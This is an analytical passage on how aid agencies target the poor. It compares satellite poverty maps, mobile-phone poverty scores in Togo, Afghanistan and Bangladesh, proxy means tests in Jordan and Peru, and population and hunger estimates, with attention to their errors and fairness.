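The models are also weak on local detail. Given only coordinates, five of the six ranked places fairly well by infant mortality, which varies gradually across regions, but their rank correlations for night lights were no higher than 0.32. A model could therefore give a poor village the same rating as the prosperous region around it. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.70 for night lights from coordinates, so this weakness may be shrinking. These tests did not include wealth itself.

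*CityLens* (2025) tested 17 models that combine language with images and found that they also struggled to predict social and economic indicators accurately across regions from satellite and street-level pictures.

### When a rough map is better than none

Supporters of transfer argue that agencies have to distribute aid even where no survey exists, and that a flawed map may be better than guesswork. *A human-machine collaborative approach measures economic development using satellite imagery* goes furthest, with a method that uses no ground truth. People judge which satellite images look more developed, and a model extends their rankings to other places. The researchers used this method to map North Korea and five of the least developed countries in Asia.

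Murugaboopathy and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If wealth and predictions follow bell curves, a map with an R² of 0.45 would find at least 54% of the poorest fifth of places. A map with the random-split R² of 0.63 would find about 64%, and choosing places at random would find 20%. This calculation ranks places from several countries together, and a map would probably find fewer of the poorest places within a single country.

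A lottery is also an easy standard to beat, since agencies usually have older data or provincial averages to use instead. Sherman and colleagues simulated a programme for the tenth of Mexicans with the lowest human development. Targeting by provincial averages reached 32% of them, compared with 44% for satellite-based municipal estimates. The model used data on Mexico's provinces, however, so the simulation did not test transfer to an unsurveyed country.

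A rough map is hardest to justify where a model can no longer distinguish between places, as in the refugee camps before retraining. Such a map can still look detailed, and people may use it instead of better local knowledge.

A small local survey can often improve a model's estimates in a new country. In Malawi, Zheng and colleagues needed only 144 survey locations, a tenth of the sample, to match rival models that used the full sample. Gaebel combined foreign and local data using a method that separates shared patterns from country-specific ones, and this beat purely local models in five of six countries. Pettersson and colleagues, who simulated aid in 17 countries left out of training, recommend that agencies budget for a small, recent survey in each region where they use a model. Their prediction intervals are guaranteed only if the places used to calibrate them resemble those being mapped.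 Where interviewers cannot go, an agency cannot measure or correct the errors in a map made with a model trained elsewhere.

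## Phone records and the people who leave none

In 2020, Togo's government had to choose cantons for Novissi, its emergency cash programme, but no survey in at least ten years had been large enough to compare them. It used a satellite map instead, produced by a model trained on surveys from neighbouring countries. The map's canton averages correlated at 0.57 with consumption in a national survey. The budget covered only 29% of the people who registered in the chosen cantons, and the map could not distinguish between people who lived near each other, so the programme used phone records to choose among those who had registered.

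### From call records to a poverty score

Togo's two mobile phone operators gave Aiken and colleagues their records of calls, text messages, data use and mobile money, a service for storing and sending cash by phone. The researchers replaced the phone numbers with codes before analysing the records.

They summarized each subscriber's records as about 900 to 1,000 numbers, such as the number of contacts, the share of calls made at night, the number of towers used and the mobile money balance. They then estimated every subscriber's daily consumption with gradient boosting, as in the Mexican test. People who registered in the 100 poorest cantons qualified if their estimate was below $1.25 a day.

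Nationally, these estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with surveyed consumption, so they account for only about a fifth of its variation. Most of that information is about location, since a model given only the places where people made their calls still reached a correlation of 0.42. A poor person who makes many calls in the capital may therefore look richer than they are.

### How many of the poorest the scores found

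Aiken and colleagues needed two surveys to test the scores. The first, from 2018–19, measured consumption across the whole country but included few households in the 100 cantons. The researchers could match 4,171 of its 6,171 households to phone records. The second, a phone survey in September 2020, reached 8,915 subscribers whose records suggested they lived in those cantons. Interviewers could not measure consumption over the phone, so the researchers used a proxy means test as the ground truth. The table shows what share of the poorest 29% each method would include if it selected 29% of people for payment.

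| Method | Rural programme (2020 survey) | National programme (2018–19 survey) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% | 29% |
| Informal workers, the programme's first rule | 22% | 24% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 32% | 40% |
| Poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% | 45% |
| Farm workers | 41% | 52% |
| Phone scores | 47% | 50% |
| Asset index | 30% | 54% |
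| Proxy means test | Used as ground truth | 63% |

In the rural programme, targeting by phone scores reached clearly more of the poorest than either kind of geographic targeting. The satellite map had already been used to pick the 100 cantons, and it helped little in finding the poorest people within them. Nationally, the phone scores were only 2 points ahead of the canton map and 2 points behind a simple rule of paying farm workers, and both differences could be due to chance. The proxy means test did much better, but the researchers fitted and tested it on the same survey. A formula in real use would be older and less accurate, and Togo had no household registry to apply one to.

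The rural figure of 47% may be too favourable, because the "poorest" in that test are the people with the lowest scores on a formula. *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2021), the working-paper version of the study, reports results for both the formula and consumption among rural households in the 2018–19 survey. A phone model trained to predict the formula's result had a correlation of 0.44 with it, but one trained to predict consumption reached only 0.31. Using the formula as ground truth made every method look better in the national data, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages.

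The first rule in the table did worse than a lottery. Novissi began in April 2020 by paying about 510,000 people around the capital, Lomé, whom the voter registry listed as informal workers. It aimed to help people who had lost work in the lockdown, who were not usually the poorest in the country.

### What the fairness audit covered

Aiken and colleagues audited the scores for fairness and found small differences in accuracy between groups, but the scores did not systematically exclude women, or any ethnic, religious or age group, more often than others. Geographic targeting produced the largest gaps in selection between groups, possibly because some groups are concentrated in particular regions.

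The audit used only the 4,171 surveyed households with matching phone records and left out the other third, who were poorer on average. Matched households consumed an average of $2.59 per person per day, compared with $2.21 for households that gave a phone number with no matching records and $1.75 for those that gave no number. The audit therefore supports a narrower claim than that of GiveDirectly, which helped run the programme and announced that the targeting "did not discriminate against vulnerable groups".

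The audit also classified households by the traits of their head, so it compared households headed by women with those headed by men. It did not examine wives or daughters in households headed by men, although Novissi paid individuals. It simulated a national programme, while the real one was rural.

In 2018–19, 79% of men and 53% of women in Togo owned a phone. In rural areas, the figures were 71% and 33%. Suppose the programme can use its scores to identify 47% of poor phone owners of either sex, and poor villagers own phones at the same rates as other villagers. The programme could then reach 33% of poor rural men (0.71 × 0.47) but only 16% of poor rural women (0.33 × 0.47). An audit of phone owners alone would show an exclusion error of 53% for both sexes, but the error among all poor villagers would be 67% for men and 84% for women.

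The real gap may have been smaller, because phone ownership probably rose before the rural programme began in November 2020, and several people could register on one phone if each had their own SIM card. But a SIM card with no recent calls or texts had no score.

### Six ways to miss out

A poor person had to pass six steps to receive money. Aiken and colleagues estimated the share of people who passed each one, often giving a range because their sources disagreed or covered different populations.

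| Step | Share who pass |
|---|---|
| Be registered to vote | 83–98% |
| Have a SIM card and access to a phone | 50–85% |
| Have used the SIM card in recent months | 72–97% |
| Try to register for the programme | 35–46% |
| Complete the registration | 72% |
| Be selected by the phone model, if poor | 47% |

The low end of the range for phones is the share of rural people who owned one, and the high end is the share of all households that had at least one. To register, people had to answer five questions in a text menu, which required basic reading skills and took four attempts on average.

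If the six steps were independent, multiplying the shares would give the proportion of poor people who received money:

- Low estimate: 0.83 × 0.50 × 0.72 × 0.35 × 0.72 × 0.47 ≈ 4%
- High estimate: 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.97 × 0.46 × 0.72 × 0.47 ≈ 13%

The steps are not independent, since someone who isn't registered to vote may also be less likely to own a phone. The researchers used the 2020 survey to follow the same people through four of the steps. Of every 100 poor phone users, fewer than one lacked a voter card, 39 never tried to register for the payments, 13 tried and failed, and the model rejected 19. The remaining 29 qualified. Multiplying separate estimates for the four steps would have given only 10 to 15.

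The result was better partly because poor people were more likely than others to try to register. The model also identified 61% of the poor people who completed registration, compared with 47% of all poor people in the survey. Aiken and colleagues suggest that poor people with low phone scores may have been more likely to register, or that the model may be better at identifying poverty among the kind of people who sign up.

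The figure of 29 in 100 leaves out everyone without an active phone, because the survey was done by phone. If phone access and recent use reduced that figure by the shares in the table, between 10% and 24% of all poor people in the chosen cantons would have qualified. A more accurate model would help only some of the rest. Among poor phone users, nearly three times as many people missed out before the model was applied as were rejected by it.

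Most of women's underrepresentation also arose before that point. Women made up only 19% of the poorest phone users in the survey and 17% of those who passed every step.

### Scores that go out of date

Phone habits and people's circumstances change over time. To measure how much this matters, the researchers used a model trained on the 2018–19 survey to choose recipients in 2020, testing it on 7,064 people with phone records from both periods. A freshly trained model had a precision of 51%. The old model's precision was 46% with current phone records and 44% with old ones, a relative loss of 10% to 14% for data roughly 18 months out of date. Choosing the poorest prefectures had a precision of 43%, so the old model had lost most of the advantage over geographic targeting.

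Some of this loss may have come from the two surveys covering different areas and using different methods. But the test left out the 21% of people in the 2020 survey whose numbers had not been on the network in 2019, and an agency relying on old records would have no score for them.

Later research has not settled how well the real programme chose its recipients. Two papers on Togo, from 2025 and 2026, still rely on surveys and phone records from 2018–19.

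### Households without phones in Afghanistan

How an agency treats people who have no score can matter more than the model. Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) studied this in 80 of the poorest villages in Afghanistan's Balkh province in *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*. An anti-poverty programme there had already identified "ultra-poor" households through community rankings and a follow-up visit. Its criteria included owning very little land and having no adult man with an income.

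Among 535 households with phone records, the phone scores identified 42% of the ultra-poor, compared with 49% for an asset index and 45% for measured consumption. A lottery would have identified 27%. Consumption did little better than the phone scores partly because the programme defined poverty differently.

Only 72% of ultra-poor households owned a phone, compared with 88% of the others. The researchers therefore added households without phones to the analysis, placing them either first or last in line. When these households came first, the phone method had a 68% chance of ranking a random ultra-poor household as poorer than a random household from the rest, compared with 72% for assets and 70% for consumption. When they came last, the phone method was only slightly better than choosing households at random.

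Prioritizing people without phones works only where lacking a phone is a good sign of poverty, and it gives phone owners a reason to hide their phones. It also fails if the agency has records from only one operator, because a household without records may use another network. In the full Afghan survey, only 16% of households had matching records, and the phone method was ineffective for that population.

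Averaging the scores over an area does not solve the problem, because neighbours' records cannot replace the missing ones. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, which uses phone and satellite data, warns that its maps may poorly represent people without phones, people who share one and customers of other operators.

### What phone use reveals in four countries

Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, ran the same tests in four countries. The correlation between predicted and surveyed assets was 0.20 in Afghanistan, 0.42 in Malawi, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire and 0.59 in Togo. These figures do not rank the countries fairly because the Afghan sample came from the villages of one province and the Malawian one from five cities, while the other two covered whole countries.

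As with satellite maps, accuracy fell when the model compared people only within rural areas or only within cities. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 nationally, but from 0.33 to 0.51 among urban residents and from 0.32 to 0.37 among rural ones. The model is therefore likely to be less accurate in a programme for the rural poor, such as Novissi's second phase, than the national figures indicate.

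Phone records also predicted lasting poverty much better than current hardship. Correlations for food security were between 0.04 and 0.17 across the four countries, so the predictions explained at most 3% of the variation. As with an asset index, this is a serious weakness in an emergency, because the scores may rank a family that has just lost its income behind families who have been poor for years. The Togo team suggested training a model to detect falls in consumption from changes in phone use, which would suit emergencies better. The four-country study could not test this because it had only one round of survey data from each country.

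### Accuracy and cost in Bangladesh

The most direct comparison with older methods comes from Cox's Bazar in southern Bangladesh. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 consumption survey of 5,006 households there and records from all four phone operators to test how well each method found the poorest 21%.

| Method | Share of the poorest found |
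|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% |
| Phone scores | 32% |
| Selection by a community meeting | 26% |
| Poorest areas | 24% |
| Lottery | 21% |

Lack of phones explains little of the poor result, since only 4% of households had none and they were no poorer on average than the rest. A more likely cause is that the programme covered a small area where people had similar living standards. Combining phone data with the proxy means test's questions worked no better than using the questions alone. In Afghanistan, by contrast, combining phone data with data on assets had worked somewhat better than using assets alone.

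The phone scores erred systematically, favouring households that made few calls and had few social ties over otherwise similar households with the same consumption. A poor family that phones often, perhaps to find work, is therefore more likely to be wrongly excluded. The scores were also slightly less accurate for households from religious or ethnic minorities, a difference the Togo audit did not find. The proxy means test was the most accurate method in every group the researchers examined.

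Phone scores are cheaper than a proxy means test because adding another household costs almost nothing. For a $5 million programme that screens 100,000 households, the researchers put the cost of screening at $177,900 with a proxy means test and $46,600 with phone scores. The saving would raise each payment from $229 to $236. Few agencies would accept that gain in return for excluding about 4,200 more of the 21,000 poorest households. Phone scores would reach about 6,700 of these households, and the proxy means test would reach about 10,900.

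Phone scores can be the better choice when a small budget has to cover a large population. The researchers used the welfare formula from the Togo study to find the budget below which phone scores do more good than a proxy means test, assuming the test costs $4 per household, the median in earlier research. This threshold is about $15 per household screened with the accuracy measured in Bangladesh and $51 with the accuracy measured in Togo. Of 95 countries, 10 have cash assistance budgets below both thresholds and 19 have budgets between them. In the other 66, a proxy means test would do more good.

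The Togo threshold is probably too high, because the calculation left out households without phones. The welfare formula also adds up gains across the whole population, so it can rate the cheaper method higher even if the same kinds of household miss out each time. Pritadrajati similarly argues that average accuracy can rise while the same families remain excluded.

Recipients' views of fairness are harder to interpret. In October 2024, Aiken and colleagues surveyed 1,100 households in villages where some payments had gone to households chosen by phone scores and others to households chosen at community meetings. Respondents were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community's choice fair than the phone-based one, even though the community-based payments were about $9 per household and the phone-based payments were $300. However, the phone-based payments had come several months earlier,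 and the programme had told villagers almost nothing about how it chose their recipients.

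## Scoring households by formula

The proxy means test found more of the poorest households in Bangladesh than phone scores did, and it is also more common. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one to target social assistance, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) lists Colombia's Sisbén registry, Pakistan's BISP cash programme and Mexico's Progresa among the systems that rely on such formulas.

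### From a survey to a score

To build the formula, a government needs a survey that measured both consumption and a set of easily observed traits. Analysts then fit a regression, usually to the logarithm of consumption:

ln(c) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here c is consumption per person, each x is a trait, each β is its weight, and ε is whatever the traits don't explain. Once the regression has set the weights, officials only need to record each applicant's traits, add up the weights and compare the result with a cutoff.

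A hypothetical formula could estimate consumption, in dollars per person per day, for a family of six who live in a brick house and own an old car.

| Trait | Weight | This family | Adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | 1.20 |
| Each household member | −0.10 | 6 | −0.60 |
| Head finished secondary school | +0.25 | No | 0 |
| Brick or concrete walls | +0.10 | Yes | +0.10 |
| Owns a car | +0.30 | Yes | +0.30 |
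| Total | | | 1.00 |

The estimate is e^1.00, or $2.72 a day, so at a poverty line of $2.15 the family gets nothing. Without the car, the score would be 0.70 and the estimate $2.01, so the family would qualify. Suppose the six family members actually consume $1.90 each and need the car to fetch water and get to work. Selling it would make them worse off, but it would also bring their estimate under the cutoff.

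The weight of 0.30 on cars may still be correct as an average. It means that car owners in the survey consumed 35% more than otherwise similar households (e^0.30 is 1.35), but that average includes owners of both new saloons and rusting pickups. If the formula had a weight of 0.60 for a new car and 0.05 for an old one, the family's estimate would be $2.12 and the family would just qualify. Each such refinement requires enough car owners in the survey to estimate the weight, and someone to check the car's age.

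### Where to put the cutoff

*A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) tested several versions of the method on data from nine African countries. Standard formulas helped screen out people who were not poor, but they also excluded many who were, which reduced the effect on poverty. Methods that concentrate on the poor generally did better. One of these, quantile regression, can estimate, for example, the consumption level that only the poorest fifth of households with given traits fall below, rather than the average consumption of those households.

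Much of this pattern arises because the formula's estimates shrink toward the mean, which puts fewer households below the poverty line than are truly below it. The table shows the errors of a hypothetical formula that explains half of the variation in log consumption, assuming that consumption and the formula's errors follow bell curves.

| Who is poor | Cutoff | Households selected | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
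|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 20% | At the poverty line | 12% | 61% | 33% |
| Poorest 20% | Raised until 20% qualify | 20% | 43% | 43% |
| Poorest 40% | At the poverty line | 36% | 35% | 28% |
| Poorest 40% | Raised until 40% qualify | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The same formula misses 61% of the poor in the first row and 30% in the last, so readers can learn little from an error rate without knowing the poverty line and the cutoff.

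Raising the cutoff can also be the quickest remedy in a crisis. In *Shooting a Moving Target*, Beuermann, Hoffmann and colleagues studied Colombia in 2020 and found that updating the data in the formula did not help. Raising the cutoff reduced exclusion errors but increased inclusion errors.

Estimates of what it would take to end poverty can easily overlook the cost of imperfect targeting. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle noted in *Reaching Poor People* (2017) that a newspaper had put the world's poverty gap, the total amount by which poor people fall below the poverty line, at roughly what Americans spend on lottery tickets. But a government could close the gap for that sum only if it knew exactly how poor everyone was. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) instead calculates the cost of transfer rules based on observable traits, which for Togo it learns from 6,171 surveyed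 households. The fewer people a rule leaves in poverty, the more of its money goes to people who did not need it.

Some of its rules also vary the size of the payment, so that a family near the cutoff gets a little less instead of nothing. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* likewise proposes a way to divide a budget that accounts for how precise each household's estimate is. In theory, this reduces the harm from a wrong score. Jordan's cash programme, Takaful, used a household's ranking to set its payment until 2021, but dropped the practice after people complained that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing.

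### Uneven errors between groups

The table also shows how a formula can treat two groups very differently even when its estimates are unbiased. Suppose 40% of rural households and 20% of urban ones are below the national poverty line, and the formula is equally accurate within each group and right about each group's average. If the cutoff is set at the poverty line, the formula misses 35% of poor rural households and 61% of poor urban ones. Poor urban families live among more people who share their traits but are better off, so the formula pulls their estimates further above the line. Adding an urban-rural indicator would not close this gap, because the formula already gets both averages right.

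Better prediction has reduced total errors more clearly than it has spread them more evenly across groups. *Human and artificial intelligence in decision systems for social development* (Noriega Campero, 2019) compared existing targeting rules with machine learning in two Latin American countries. Machine learning could have extended coverage to nearly a million more people on the same budgets, but both the old rules and the new ones produced disparities between subgroups. Noriega Campero therefore proposed a tool that lets different social institutions set their own fairness requirements, which returns the choice between fairness measures to officials instead of leaving it to the software.

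A few percentage points in a national registry can amount to a million people, so a number that large need not mean a large gain in accuracy. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* reviews later research and describes the gains from flexible machine-learning methods as often modest and dependent on the setting and the measure.

Indonesia is a natural place to try adding geography, because the same house or job can go with different living standards across its thousands of islands. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025), in *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, used about 1.5 million survey records from 2016 to 2020 and counted the poorest 40% as poor. They grouped neighbouring districts into clusters and trained a separate model for each, with data on the surrounding areas as extra inputs. Exclusion error fell to 20%, from 28% with standard machine learning, so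 the spatial models found 80 of every 100 poor households instead of 72. This gain is worthwhile if inclusion error did not rise as a result.

But the gain may not have gone to the poorest regions. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray measured how closely average spending in a district resembles that of its neighbours, on a scale where 0 means no resemblance. The figure was 0.42 among richer districts and 0.19 among poorer ones. Information about neighbours is therefore less useful in poor districts, and a national error rate can't show whether households there benefited.

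Real programmes can also fall far short of such simulations. Devpolicy's *Who gets help and why* describes two Indonesian case studies in which cash transfers reached only 44% and 23% of the households that villagers ranked as poor. It attributes this to simple asset indicators, poor data management and weak coordination between agencies. Villagers may also define poverty differently from a consumption-based poverty line, so the formula accounts for only part of the shortfall.

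Asking the villagers to choose would change who is left out. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues found that community meetings selected more widows and widowers than the other methods. Neighbours may know that a widow has nobody to support her, which isn't clear from a list of her possessions. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray review research on nine programmes across six Sahel countries, which found that proxy means tests identified poor households better than communities did, but that neither worked well where nearly everyone was poor.

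### Jordan's Takaful programme

Jordan's government launched Takaful in May 2019 with World Bank loans. The National Aid Fund, the agency in charge, first removes applicants who fail basic rules, such as non-citizens and those with incomes above the official poverty line. It then uses 57 indicators to estimate the income and wealth of the remaining households, ranks them, and pays the poorest until it runs out of places. In 2023 the monthly payment ranged from 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192). The fund would not publish the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were constantly changing.

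Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) documents how this worked for applicants, based on 70 interviews conducted between October 2021 and April 2023. Thirty-six were with people or families who had applied to Takaful, and nine were with people who had applied for support without saying which kind. The other interviewees included charity staff, officials, and shopkeepers who file applications for customers. The researchers also read World Bank documents and posts in two Facebook groups. The interviewees were not a random sample, so their accounts can show how a rule excludes a poor family but not how often that happens.

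Cars came up repeatedly. A car less than five years old disqualifies a household, and an older one lowers its chances. Mariam, who lives in one of the country's poorest villages, told the researchers that her family used its car to carry water and sometimes could not afford the diesel. The family received payments in 2021 and lost them in 2022. She blamed the car, but nobody outside the fund can check this without knowing the formula's weights.

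High electricity use also counts against a household. Nearly everyone the researchers asked about electricity used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a national median of 300. Richer people may well use more power on average, but poor families in draughty flats with old heaters also use a lot. A 2020 survey in Amman found that almost three quarters of low- to middle-income households lived in poorly insulated apartments.

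The application form creates another problem, because the fund allows stated expenses to exceed stated income by only about 20%. Families that survive on credit or help from relatives therefore have to report that their income nearly covers their expenses. A father of two who earned 250 dinars a month at a coffee shop, and spent more than that, had to understate his expenses before the form would go through. Overstating income is riskier, because the fund ranks a household by its declared income whenever that is higher than the estimate from the indicators.

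Human Rights Watch found the clearest case of unequal treatment in how the fund measures household size. Larger families have a better chance of qualifying, but only Jordanian members count, and Jordanian women cannot pass their citizenship to their children. The fund therefore treats a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and four children as a household of one. In the invented formula above, counting one person instead of six would raise the estimate by 65%. Households headed by women get some priority in the ranking, which may partly compensate, but most married women are not heads of household under Jordanian law, and the money goes to the head.

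Many of the refusals were due to a shortage of places rather than the formula. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so the fund would have had to turn away at least 70% of applicants however well it ranked them.

The World Bank replied that Takaful was among the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty programmes in Jordan. The *Jordan National Aid Fund NAF Cash Transfer Program Fact Sheet* reports that in 2021 the programme reduced poverty by an estimated 1.4 percentage points and inequality by 0.7 points, the largest effect of any programme in the government's budget and the largest per dinar spent. This is consistent with the interviews, because the Bank compared Takaful with Jordan's other spending, and a programme can rank first in that comparison while repeatedly passing over women with foreign husbands.

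Jordan has since expanded the system. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) presented it as best practice. In 2025 the National Aid Fund paid monthly transfers to 248,912 households through all its programmes and added 15,000 households to the unified programme that grew out of Takaful, according to the annual report summarised in Zawya's *Jordan*. UNICEF's *Social Protection* reports that a new national strategy for 2025 to 2033 followed 19 consultation sessions with more than 900 people. The fund's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2025), which it updated in May 2025 for a further round of financing, still mentions proxy means testing.

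### Wrong records and wrong predictions in Peru

A household can lose money because the formula's prediction is wrong or because the data about the household are false. Correcting the record and running the formula again is one way to tell which. If the family in the invented example had sold its car two years ago but the vehicle registry still listed it, deleting the entry would lower the estimate from $2.72 to $2.01 and the family would qualify. If the family still owns the car, the record is accurate and the error is in the prediction.

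*Uncovering algorithmic harm in Peru's pension program* (Torres López, 2025) describes how journalists investigated why so many older people were losing Pensión 65, a social programme for the elderly, without explanation. They traced the removals to SISFOH, the national system that classifies households as poor or not poor using administrative records and data from home visits. People who need the pension can lose it when this information is incomplete or officials misinterpret it.

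But SISFOH also often fails to identify extreme poverty in cities and does not account for the isolation that can come with old age. Cleaner records would not fix either problem. The earlier calculation predicts the urban failure if extreme poverty is rarer in Peru's cities than in its countryside, but the investigation did not test that explanation.

This distinction affects the remedy. An old woman can challenge a false entry about a car, but she has no error to correct if her records are accurate and people with her traits are usually better off than she is. Jordan's rule on foreign relatives fits neither category. The fund could have perfect data and an accurate regression and still leave the children out of the count, so only a change in the rule would help them.

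### The argument for universal benefits

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to stop ranking households and pay benefits to everyone in broad categories, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. An agency would then need a birth certificate instead of 57 indicators, and owning a car would no longer affect eligibility.

Supporters can point to the poor record of targeted programmes. *AllotNet* (2026) cites a comparison of schemes in 25 countries in which every poverty-targeted scheme had an exclusion error of at least 44%. Limited budgets explain some of this, because no formula can reach most of the poor when programmes have too few places. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* reports that social assistance of all kinds covers on average only 17% of the poorest fifth of people in low-income countries, compared with 77% in high-income countries.

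The difficulty with universal payments is their cost. The formula in the earlier table, set to select 20% of households, would deliver 57% of its money to the poorest fifth and miss 43% of those households. An equal payment to every household would miss nobody, but only 20% of the money would go to the poorest fifth, so the government would need almost three times the budget to give them as much in total. A benefit for children or older people would fall in between if their families are poorer than average.

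The consultancy Development Pathways estimated that a modest package of child, disability and old-age benefits in Jordan would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, less than 1% of GDP, and slightly more than 2% of GDP by 2035. At the 2025 rate, the National Aid Fund's monthly transfers came to about 254 million dinars a year, an average of 85 dinars a month for each household. Redirecting that money would almost cover the first year, but many of the families who now receive 85 dinars would probably get less.

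The World Bank and the International Labour Organization disagree largely about whether the budget can grow. The World Bank endorses universal social protection as a long-term goal but considers targeting one of the most cost-effective options for governments with little money. The International Labour Organization says governments can raise new revenue or move existing funds, and that the spending can stimulate enough economic activity to more than pay for itself. If the budget stays fixed, dropping the formula spares poor families from wrong scores but spreads the same money over many people who are not poor.

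## Estimates of hunger, displacement and disaster damage

Household formulas estimate long-term living standards, but emergency needs change quickly with each new shock. A flood can leave a better-off town without food while a poorer district nearby stays dry and needs only its usual support. Agencies also need to know how many people live in each place, which a ranking of villages by wealth doesn't show.

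### How an undercount lowers an area's claim

The number of people in need depends on two estimates:

people in need = population × share of people in need

In an invented example, an agency divides 70,000 food rations between two districts in proportion to estimated need. It has measured the severity of hunger correctly, but its population map shows only half of the rural district's people.

| | Urban district | Rural district |
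|---|---|---|
| True population | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Share in need | 30% | 40% |
| True number in need | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Population on the map | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Estimated number in need | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Rations | 42,000 | 28,000 |
| Rations per person in need | 0.70 | 0.35 |

With correct population figures, each district would get one ration for every two people in need. With the faulty map, people in the hungrier district get half as much as people in the other. If the map missed half the people in both districts, the agency would divide the rations correctly but ask its donors for half as much food.

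The same arithmetic applies to real appeals. The World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) estimated that nearly 19.5 million people in Sudan, two in every five, faced crisis levels of hunger, which implies a population of about 49 million. If that population figure were 10% too low, the count would leave out about 2 million hungry people, even if the two-in-five share were correct.

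### Whether population maps miss rural people

Population grids divide the world into small cells, often 100 metres or 1 kilometre wide. Their makers spread census totals for larger areas over the cells, using satellite data on buildings, lights and water.

Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, checked five population grids against records of people displaced by dams. National authorities report how many people each dam project resettled, and satellite images show the land the reservoir covered. For 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, they added up the people each grid placed on that land five to nine years before the dam's completion. The best grid, WorldPop, undercounted them by 53%, and the worst, GHS-POP, by 84%. The shortfall was no smaller in richer countries. WorldPop's shortfall fell from about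 80% for 2000 to 32% for 2010, the last year in the test.

Makers of several of the grids dispute the conclusion. In their reply to the study, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues argue that the grids often put these people in the wrong place rather than leaving them out. The grids are built as if lakes and rivers never change. A population map for 2000 that uses a later map of water therefore shows nobody on land that a dam has since flooded, and places its residents in nearby cells. Uhl and colleagues estimate that reservoirs cause such shifts for less than 2% of the world's rural population.

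WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* adds that the differences between grids largely disappear when the comparison extends 5 kilometres beyond the reservoirs. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the grids are right, because they all rely on censuses, and a village that the census missed would be missing from every grid.

Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, raise further objections. Some residents leave long before a dam is finished, so a grid that correctly shows the valley's population falling looks wrong. Also, 203 of the 307 areas are in China. Excluding them leaves the overall result similar, but the GRUMP grid's shortfall drops from 67% to 12%, while WorldPop's rises from 53% to 71%. Láng-Ritter and colleagues recommend WorldPop as the least biased grid, but that advice seems to depend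 on including the Chinese reservoirs.

Koebe and colleagues also make a weaker objection, that percentage errors are misleading where few people lived, as at a German reservoir with about 13 residents. This matters for the figures for Germany, but the headline percentages are calculated from the total number of people in all 307 areas, so tiny settlements hardly affect them.

The study is therefore poor evidence that half of the world's rural people are missing from the data. According to an authors' note since added to Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted. The evidence that grids misplace people locally is stronger, and some of it does not involve dams. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) found that GHS-POP overestimates the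 population of city centres and underestimates it on the outskirts, where its errors are also larger.

Placing people in the wrong grid cell matters little if an agency plans by district and the cell is in the right district, but it matters a great deal if the agency wants to count the people living on a flood plain. Better settlement data may help. *Can satellite maps accurately count people where censuses are missing?*, from the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, describes a test against Colombia's 2018 census in which outlines of individual buildings gave better results than coarser maps of built-up land.

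### Official hunger figures

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is the main international system for measuring hunger emergencies. In each country, a working group from the government, UN agencies and charities reviews household surveys alongside information on prices, conflict and disasters. The surveys cover what families eat and how they cope with shortages, for example by skipping meals. The group then agrees in private on how many people in each area belong in each of five phases, from minimal hunger to famine. An area is in crisis, or phase 3, if at least 20% of its people are in phase 3 or worse. According to the University of Illinois, agencies used the IPC to allocate more than $6 billion of aid a year as of 2024.

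People, not algorithms, make these classifications. But researchers use them as the ground truth for hunger forecasts, so a forecasting model can learn the working groups' errors.

*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, by Michelson, Kim, Baylis and Lentz, found that the groups tended to underestimate hunger, although many donors suspect them of exaggerating it to attract money. The paper covered nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. If the 20% cutoff had no influence, the number of areas at each level of hunger should follow a fairly smooth curve. But there were 46% more areas than expected at a hunger level of about 15%, just under the cutoff, and 15% to 19% fewer at levels of 25% and 30%.

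For 1,849 of the assessments, the researchers also had the survey indicators the groups had used. A simple average of these indicators put 293.1 million people in phase 3 or worse. The official total was 226.9 million, about 23% fewer. Both totals count people again each time a group reassessed their area. Undercounts outnumbered overcounts in 14 of the 15 countries. Most of the gap arose far from the 20% cutoff.

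An average of indicators is not a true count of hungry people. The indicators often disagree, and a group may have good local reasons to discount one, although leaving out any single indicator didn't change the result. The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed more, so areas with conflicting evidence are the most likely to lose aid. Michelson and colleagues could not observe the meetings, but they suggest that analysts may err on the low side because donors already suspect exaggeration, or may allow for food aid they expect.

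*Inside the black box* found that the groups often weight the same indicators differently in different places, and sometimes in the same place at different times. Local conditions can justify this, but it means two districts with identical survey results may end up in different phases.

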